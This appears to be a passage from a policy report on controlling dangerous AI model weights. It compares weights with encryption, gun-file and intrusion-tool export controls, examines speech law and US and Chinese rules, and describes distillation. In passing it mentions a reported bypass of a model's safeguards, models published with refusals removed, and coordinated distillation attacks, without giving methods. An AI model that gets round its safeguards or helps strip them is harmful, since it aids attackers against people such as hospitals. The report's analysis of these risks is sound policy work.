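Copyright can sustain an industry even when infringement is widespread. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted about 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024. The recorded music industry earned $29.6 billion that year, according to its trade body, the IFPI. A label loses revenue gradually as more people copy its music, and it can stay in business as long as enough listeners pay.

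A control meant to keep a dangerous model from every hostile user has to meet a different standard from copyright enforcement. Suppose enforcement cuts a person's chance of finding a free copy from 30% to 20%. If everyone in a film's audience looks for a free copy first and buys the film if they fail, the studio sells to 80% of its audience instead of 70%, and its revenue rises by a seventh. Now suppose ten criminal groups are looking for a model, and each has the same chance of finding it, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them gets it falls only from 97% to 89%, and that group can pass it on to the other nine, so a hospital they might attack is only slightly safer.

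Some unauthorized copying benefits the public, because people who would never have paid get to hear the music. Eckersley estimates that fully enforcing existing copyright law would destroy 18% to 32% of the social value of music. A hostile group's copy of a dangerous model has no such public benefit.

The remedies also differ, because damages can compensate a studio for lost sales but can't reverse a death caused by misuse of a model. TRIPS treats intellectual property as a private right and leaves it largely to owners to find infringers and take them to court. A government that forbids developers to publish their own weights can't rely on the owners in this way, so it has to pay for detection itself.

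The most successful remedy for piracy has been to sell reliable access at a low price, as streaming services did with music. A model developer can likewise make theft less attractive to ordinary customers. But this remedy is unavailable for dangerous uses, because a responsible seller would refuse to help a group that wants a model to attack a hospital.

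## Encryption software and gun files as security precedents

Governments have also restricted files because of what people could do with them. The United States limited exports of encryption software through the 1990s, and since 2013 it has had disputes over restricting printable gun designs. Also in 2013, 41 countries agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. These cases resemble dangerous model weights more closely than pirated films do, because the person who wanted to spread the file had often made it.

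### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The United States put it on the Munitions List alongside weapons, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption. Friends posted it online, and it soon reached other countries. In 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then PGP had users around the world.

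The controls covered software on a disk but not the same software in a printed book. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook containing program code, then refused him a licence for a disk with the same code. MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program from them.

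Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued, and in April 1996 federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code was speech.

That November President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. SAN credits the ruling with pushing him to act, but software companies had also been complaining for years about lost foreign sales. The new rules still required a licence to post encryption source code online. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Patel ruled against these rules too in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government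 appealed.

Bernstein won again before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in May 1999. The government asked for a larger panel to rehear the case, and the court withdrew its opinion on 30 September. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department created an exemption for publicly available source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. To use it, publishers only had to notify the government. The revised rules also let companies sell most retail encryption abroad after one technical review. Bernstein challenged these rules, but his case ended without a final appellate ruling.

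The controls did little to delay people who went looking for encryption, but they did delay its use in ordinary products. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export software only if it used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find the key to a message encrypted by Netscape's export browser in eight days. Netscape's domestic edition used 128-bit keys, which would have taken the same machines up to 2^88 (about 300 trillion trillion) times as long to find.

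Many Americans used the weak edition too, because it was easier to download. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade encryption.

Foreign competition probably did more than the courts to end the controls. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were therefore losing customers because of controls on technology that foreign programmers already knew how to build. Online shops and banks also needed encryption that criminals could not break.

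### A pistol in a file

In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the company to remove the files while the department considered whether posting them was an unlicensed arms export. The company complied, but other people had already put copies on The Pirate Bay.

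Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015. Courts refused to suspend the controls while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the company publish its gun files, change the rules and pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change within days of the files going back online. The government later moved most gun designs to the Commerce Department's list. Since 2021 that department has required a licence to post files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame.

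According to the appeals court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), Defense Distributed took its gun files off its website in July 2018 after a letter from New Jersey. Over the next few months, it mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, the state made it a crime to distribute such files to people in New Jersey who were not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The company resumed online distribution in 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

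The laws have therefore changed how the original publisher behaves, but they cannot retrieve the copies from 2013. Like the removal of AI models from hosting sites, the laws are more likely to stop casual users than determined ones.

### Tools for breaking into computers

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of sensitive goods and technologies, and each applies them through its own export laws. In December 2013, after reports that governments were using European spyware against dissidents, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". It covered the systems used to create, deliver and control such software, but not the software itself. Otherwise, someone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might have needed an export licence.

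The entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which caused trouble for security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to demonstrate it and sends the program to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received hundreds of comments, many from researchers and companies warning that they would need licences for routine work. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

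The United States dropped its draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, and narrowed the wording on software. The United States did not adopt the revised entry until 2021.

The entry was meant for businesses like the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails and program code. Within days, criminals began using flaws described in them, without buying anything from the company. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, which made it harder for the company to sell its product and support abroad, but the leaked files were already public.

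### How weights compare

| Question | Encryption | Gun files | Intrusion tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large and usable was the file? | It fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary computer | A user could email it, but had to print and assemble the gun | Often small, but useful only until someone fixed the flaw it exploited |
| Who already held it? | Users and programmers in many countries | Thousands of people before the 2013 order | Spyware companies, governments and criminals |
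| How many states enforced? | Many, but the United States was unusually strict about published software | The United States, New Jersey under its own law, and a few other countries | Wassenaar's members, each in its own way |
| What remained scarce? | Very little | Ammunition, reliable parts and some skill | New flaws and skilled operators |

Model weights are much larger than encryption software, which gives them some protection that the software lacked. Kimi K3, a large model published by Moonshot AI, would fill more than a million floppy disks, or 780 million printed pages at 2,000 bytes a page. Even a 3.5-gigabyte model would take 1.75 million pages. Nobody is likely to get weights past an export rule by printing them, but anyone who can use BitTorrent doesn't need to.

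The knowledge behind encryption was much harder to contain than an unreleased model is, because researchers had published the main mathematical ideas in the 1970s and a competent programmer in any country could turn them into working software. A programmer can't work out a model's weights from a paper describing it, so a rival has to train its own model, which takes chips, data and money. Government controls on an unreleased model therefore protect something that others may lack until they catch up.

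That advantage disappears once someone publishes a model of similar ability. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since 16 July 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Keeping a similarly capable model from foreign users would repeat the mistake of the late encryption controls, unless that model could do something dangerous that Kimi K3 cannot.

Controlling AI models may also require fewer countries to cooperate than controlling encryption did. Hoffman's survey found encryption producers in 35 countries besides the United States. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI chip clusters and China about 15%. An agreement between those two would cover most training capacity, though a third country might need only a small part of the remaining tenth to train a dangerous model.

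The largest models also differ from encryption software because they need special equipment, which PGP did not. Small models are closer to PGP in this respect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The physical inputs for making guns are also difficult to control. Police in New South Wales printed two Liberators in 2013 for about 35 Australian dollars each, and one burst when they fired it. Builders who want a more reliable gun may buy a kit or metal parts. A 2022 US federal rule required serial numbers and background checks for kits, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 as within the agency's authority. In August 2026, a Texas judge held the rule unconstitutional and blocked it for Defense Distributed and some of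 its customers, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports that several states are now turning to controls on the printers themselves. Printers, like chips, have many harmless uses, so restricting them burdens hobbyists and small manufacturers.

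The encryption case does not show that governments always exaggerate the danger of letting a file spread, because police and intelligence agencies did lose access to some messages, as they had feared. But strong encryption mainly protects its users, and most of its benefits came from ordinary shoppers, companies and banks having it. A model that finds software flaws also helps defenders, but an attacker with a copy can harm people who have never used it. The benefits and harms have to be weighed for each model, and the good outcome with encryption is weak evidence about how they compare.

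### Are weights speech?

American courts may prevent the government from controlling some files at all. The First Amendment protects speech, especially against prior restraint, which means forbidding people to publish without official permission. If weights count as speech, a law requiring a licence to release them would be open to challenge as a prior restraint.

The encryption cases established less than the phrase "code is speech" suggests, though people often cite them for it. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit majority held that cryptographers used source code to express and test ideas, but it gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. According to Internet Library, Judge Bright, one of the two judges in the majority, saw merit in the dissent, which treated encryption code as a tool. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding.

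*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. But it held that the government could regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a rule must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

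The case about DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, shows how the government can win under that test. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code could be speech between programmers, but it upheld the ban on posting DeCSS because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

Krause's opinion of February 2026 went further in the government's favour. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not automatically cover code, and that anyone claiming its protection must show an expressive use. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its gun files expressed, but the court did not hold that a gun file can never be speech. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond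 (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

Weights seem harder to defend as speech than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights because of what they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. The DeCSS ruling supports this, but *Junger* left the question open, and the court in *Bernstein* ruled against such a restriction before withdrawing its opinion.

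Lawfare has also published the opposite argument, that language models are models of expressive activity and arguably count as pure speech themselves. Laws restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government purpose and narrow means. This argument seems to conflate the weights with the text they help produce, which is like treating a printing press as speech because it produces speech. Still, restricting a tool for expression can violate the First Amendment. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers.

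The Third Circuit's test may produce different results for different people who share the same file. A researcher who sends weights to colleagues so they can check a claim about how the model works resembles Bernstein. An anonymous user who posts a model with its refusals removed, for anyone to run, has a weaker case. No appeals court appears to have ruled on either situation, and scholars disagree about how much room the government has to regulate. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent Supreme Court decisions leave it little room to do so.

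The First Amendment binds only American governments, but how courts apply it to model weights also matters abroad. If they decided that developers had a right to publish dangerous weights, the United States could become a haven for publishing them, against its own government's wishes. It would then be in a weak position to ask China to stop its developers from doing the same.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to decide. The regime would then be less likely to collapse if a court later ruled that weights are speech.

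Earlier cases suggest what procedural protections controls on model weights would need. In the majority opinion in *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher objected that the encryption rules burdened scientific expression before publication, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court had required film censors to decide within a short deadline and to go to court to prove that a film should be banned, with prompt review by a judge. Controls on weights could use the same procedure, with published criteria for what makes a model too dangerous. The deadline would be difficult to set because testing a new model for dangerous abilities may take weeks, and a developer that may publish when time runs out has little reason to help the testers finish sooner.

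The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models had few of these protections. It required Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes' notice. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the public never saw the criteria and that officials negotiated the terms for lifting the order in private. The order concerned access to models on Anthropic's servers, not the publication of weights, so a court might treat it differently. But a developer that wanted to publish weights would have known no more about what the government would allow.

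## What counts as an export of a model

Customs officers can inspect a machine tool as it leaves the country, but a developer can give foreigners the use of a model in several ways. It can send the weights to a data centre abroad, let a foreign engineer work on them in the developer's own country, answer foreigners' queries over the internet, or publish the weights. Governments disagree about which of these are exports. The position the United States took in 2026 is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance.

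### From a list to a penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list that gives each controlled item a code. An exporter finds the code for its product and checks whether the destination, customer or intended use requires a licence. If so, the exporter applies, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, for example, BIS normally refuses. Some exports qualify for an exception and need no application. Products not listed individually can go to most places, but not to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies or certain military users.

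BIS can also tell a single company in writing that it needs a licence to export something that others can export without one. In April 2025 it used one of these "is informed" letters to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China. According to National Law Review, the only public record was a filing by Nvidia, which took a charge of $5.5 billion.

American law defines an export broadly. Emailing controlled software abroad is an export. So is revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rules also still apply after an item leaves the United States. Moving a chip from Singapore to Vietnam can require an American licence, and "foreign direct product" rules extend the controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

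Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil fines and cut a company off from American exports. These penalties are a serious threat to a company that depends on American chips, customers or banks, but much less of one to an anonymous user who uploads a stolen file from abroad.

### An entry for closed weights

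In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS created the first entry for model weights, with the code 4E091. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second, would need about four months to do that many.

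Sending these weights to any foreign country required a licence. An exception allowed transfers to companies headquartered in trusted countries, including 18 listed partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they stored the weights under strict security. BIS would presume denial of licences for companies headquartered elsewhere. A foreign direct product rule extended the entry to weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to American controls, and to later fine-tuned or compressed versions. A developer in the Gulf that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips would have needed permission from the American government to send it to India.

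BIS excluded published weights from its controls. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreigner who can download a better model gains little from a worse one. But this second exclusion meant that developers in other countries could narrow the American controls. If a Chinese company had published a more powerful model than any published before, the controls would no longer have covered closed American models less powerful than that one.

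The entry never had much practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it through a formal notice, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, though many accounts date the rescission to that announcement. National Law Review warned in mid-2026 that Commerce could start enforcing the rule again without notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded in May that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

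On 19 November 2026, BIS removed 4E091, the American control list's only entry written for model weights, in a rule that mainly concerned chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Embargoes and blacklists still apply to weights. Commerce also controls some weights through the chips that produce them. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, on nine conditions. One requires cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

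### Three weeks without Fable

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in early June 2026. Within days, a researcher at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the requirement also covered some Anthropic employees. The company could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It noted that the same bypass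 affected models that had been on the market for months.

Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. On 26 June, a second letter allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but it did not exempt Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American institutions.

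Commerce could withdraw the models worldwide without another government's help because the weights were still on machines that Anthropic and its chosen hosts controlled. Commerce could not have used the letter to withdraw published weights.

### Did anything leave the country?

Commerce relied on two legal powers. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A provision of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

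Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that an order covering foreigners from every country rested on military-intelligence grounds, and notes that Commerce did not explain which military uses the models enabled. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require licences worldwide.

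A larger difficulty is that both powers concern exports and other transfers of an item. A user in Canada who asks Fable a question receives text, while the weights stay on the server. BIS had long treated such arrangements as services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code passes to the user. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a "release", because such access does not reveal the technology.

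Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to respond that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs. The essay compares this with the treatment of software. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them the runnable object code is not, even though a skilled engineer could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's output should not count as a release of the model just because outputs can be used to copy its abilities. The comparison is good evidence of what the current rules mean, but weaker evidence of what they ought to cover, since their drafters were not thinking about AI models.

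The essay also describes a narrower theory from Rozenshtein, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a missile part. There would then be no dispute over whether anything was released, because the user receives the answer. But most answers contain no such information, and Commerce restricted the models as a whole.

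The essay suggests that an exemption for widely disseminated software might protect Anthropic. That seems doubtful, because the company sold access widely but never published the weights. The Treasury can use sanctions to restrict services, including some cloud services for Russia, but the statute that grants this power bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

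The critics have the stronger argument under the rules as they stood in June. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown's lawyers reasonably infer that BIS lacks this power now, though legislatures sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Fable returned eight days later, so a court might conclude that little remained to decide.

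The bill had still not passed when BIS claimed a different power over remote access in November. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule can also count computing used by a customer from elsewhere if that customer provides AI models to a Chinese company, so a data centre in Malaysia that hosts a model for a European firm may have to ask who the firm's clients are.

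BIS has a stronger case for regulating remote access here than it had in June, because the chips are on the control list and have physically left the country. Still, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the 2018 Act authorizes the whole rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported the bill that would give it power to regulate remote access. The November rule does not cover a prompt that a Chinese user sends to a server in the United States, because no chip has gone abroad.

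### China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of these conditions:

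- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Training compute and size pick out different models. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens.

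Many large models use only a small part of their parameters to process each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold that both countries use, but the Chinese draft would cover it because of its size. A model with a quarter as many parameters, 500 billion, that uses all of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above that threshold.

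The ranking condition will be harder to apply. A developer knows its model's size, but the model's rank depends on what rivals have released and on who draws up the ranking, so the same weights could need a licence in March but not in June.

A smaller model could also need a licence because of its training data. The draft bans exports of models that provide services after training on what Chinese law calls "core data", and restricts exports of those trained on "important data", even if the data never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) describes an exception where important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the developer takes security measures and the model meets other conditions, such as not reproducing the important data in its answers.

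*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation of when selling a model abroad would count as exporting it. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Selling the model's answers over a network is therefore not an export of the model, but installing the model abroad is. A company that installs it on its own cloud there could get an automatic licence.

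The spokesperson also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device. These versions still consist of weights, which leave China when a phone containing them does. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the "lightweight" label, because officials have not defined in detail which versions qualify.

The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its size would bring it under the proposed controls if Moonshot AI had not already published the weights. A successor would need a licence for its first publication. The spokesperson promised that open-source releases would receive licences automatically, more or less on filing.

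The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies. The draft bans exports of certain tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. A developer that published such a tool would apparently break the law, but the public-domain exclusion would then seem to let anyone else share it.

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement that introduced the draft, already requires an exporter to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad or lets control of that technology pass to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter reports who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price.

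A Chinese developer that licenses weights covered by the draft to a foreign hosting company must therefore register now, even though it does not yet need a licence under the new entries. It is less clear whether a developer must register before publishing weights under an open licence, which also lets foreigners use them. Akin describes the scope of the duty to register as unsettled.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describe the changes as proposals. The ministries appear not to have announced their adoption by then.

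### Four ways to share a model

The table compares how 4E091, the June letter and the Chinese draft treat the weights they cover. BIS has since removed 4E091, and the Chinese licence requirements are not yet law.

| What the developer does | Entry 4E091 | June letter to Anthropic | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends weights to a data centre abroad | Licence, with an exception for secure storage by trusted companies | Licence | Licence, automatic for the company's own cloud |
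| Lets a foreign employee at home work with the weights | No licence for permanent staff of companies from trusted countries | Licence until 26 June, when Commerce exempted Anthropic's staff for Mythos 5 | Apparently no licence while the technology stays in China |
| Answers a prompt from abroad | No licence | Licence, on a disputed reading of the law | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Apparently no licence | Unclear | Automatic licence for restricted technology |

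The United States and China treat foreign employees differently because American law depends on nationality as well as location. If a Canadian engineer opens a controlled file in San Francisco, that may count as a "deemed export." If a Canadian engineer opens one in Shanghai, the file has not left China, and none of the registration cases mentions foreign staff. The Chinese approach is easier for companies that hire foreigners, but it relies more on their own security. An engineer who copies the file and flies home has exported it under either approach, though by then the authorities may be unable to get it back.

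How the rules treat publication matters most for keeping a dangerous file from spreading. American export rules generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain freely. BIS has written special provisions for encryption source code and files for making guns, but it wrote none to stop the publication of weights under 4E091. A developer could apparently have posted its weights online for any company in Brazil to download, even though it would almost certainly have been unable to get a licence to send them to a single Brazilian company. Anthropic might have argued that the June letter did not cover publication either, although Commerce would surely have resisted that argument.

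BIS had practical reasons to exclude published weights. It could not recall a published file, and in January 2025 no open-weight model was known to exceed its threshold. China's ministry wants to encourage open-source development. But a non-proliferation control has to apply to owners who want to publish, and 4E091 did not. The Chinese licence lets officials block a release beforehand, but they would have to stop granting it automatically.

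### The shared lists

Neither the Wassenaar Arrangement's list nor the European Union's appears to have an entry for model weights as such, though some models could come under other entries. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion tools is limited to specially designed software, so it might cover a model trained only to write break-in programs, but probably not a general model that can also write them. Both lists exempt software and technology in the public domain, so they leave published models uncontrolled, as 4E091 did.

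Adding weights to the Wassenaar list would be difficult because its members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a new entry. China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models, is not a member. In 2025 the EU added quantum computers and other items to its own list after the international bodies had failed to agree on them, and it could in principle do the same with weights.

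European law treats making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, which clearly covers offering a file for download. Whether it would also cover letting someone query a model depends on whether the model's answers make the technology available, which is much the same question as in the American dispute. European law has no general deemed-export rule for sharing technology with a foreign employee inside the EU.

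### Relying on someone else's model

President Macron raised the June shutdown at a G7 lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. A country is at a disadvantage if attackers have such a model and its defenders have lost theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that this danger lies mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still result from basic failures such as unpatched software and default passwords.

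Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, and Russia revived its old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will pay for a substitute when they cannot fully trust a promise of access.

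Building a substitute for the leading AI models is harder. The cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control most of the computing power for it. According to National Law Review, Stanford University counted 59 notable models released in 2025 by American organizations, 35 by Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. Some national projects begin with foreign weights. K2 Think, from the United Arab Emirates, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION has moved to a Qwen base.

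Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller states focus on running models under their own control rather than training frontier models. At the price assumed earlier, renting 64 chips to serve Kimi K3 costs $2.8 million a year, which most governments can easily afford, while training a comparable model may cost hundreds of times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional facilities, investment in specialists and better basic security.

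Open-weight models are a usable but weaker fallback. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. The test also measured skill at attacking, which is only indirect evidence of how well a model would help a hospital defend itself.

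The fallback depends on China too. Woodward and Rogoyski warned in August that Beijing could restrict its companies' later models, for example after someone used one against Chinese interests. The October draft would create a legal means of doing so, although the ministry now promises automatic licences. Countries that have already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep their copies, but these would fall behind as closed models improved.

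These fears make it harder to win support for wider controls on weights. A government that lost access to Fable overnight has a reason to keep downloadable models in circulation, including some that Washington considers dangerous. Because of the June shutdown, states in the twenty-state example would want more in return for cooperating. The United States could reduce those demands by guaranteeing access to states that enforce the controls, but they would have to believe that it would not withdraw that access in a later letter.

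## Copying a model's abilities without copying its file

Even if a developer never loses its weights file, rivals can acquire some of its model's abilities by distillation.

### Teacher and student

To distil a model, a developer sends it questions, saves the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from those graded attempts.

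The teacher's answers are most useful for training a student model when they include its reasoning, the steps it writes out before reaching a conclusion. A student trained on those steps may learn a method rather than just individual answers. Developers of closed models therefore often hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

Distilling a model requires chips and a partly trained student, and produces a different and usually weaker model, whereas a thief who steals the weights can run the original immediately. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

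Distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use because a single prompt looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Variations on that prompt become suspicious when they arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### What the student learns

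In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a test of how much one model can gain from training on another's output. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

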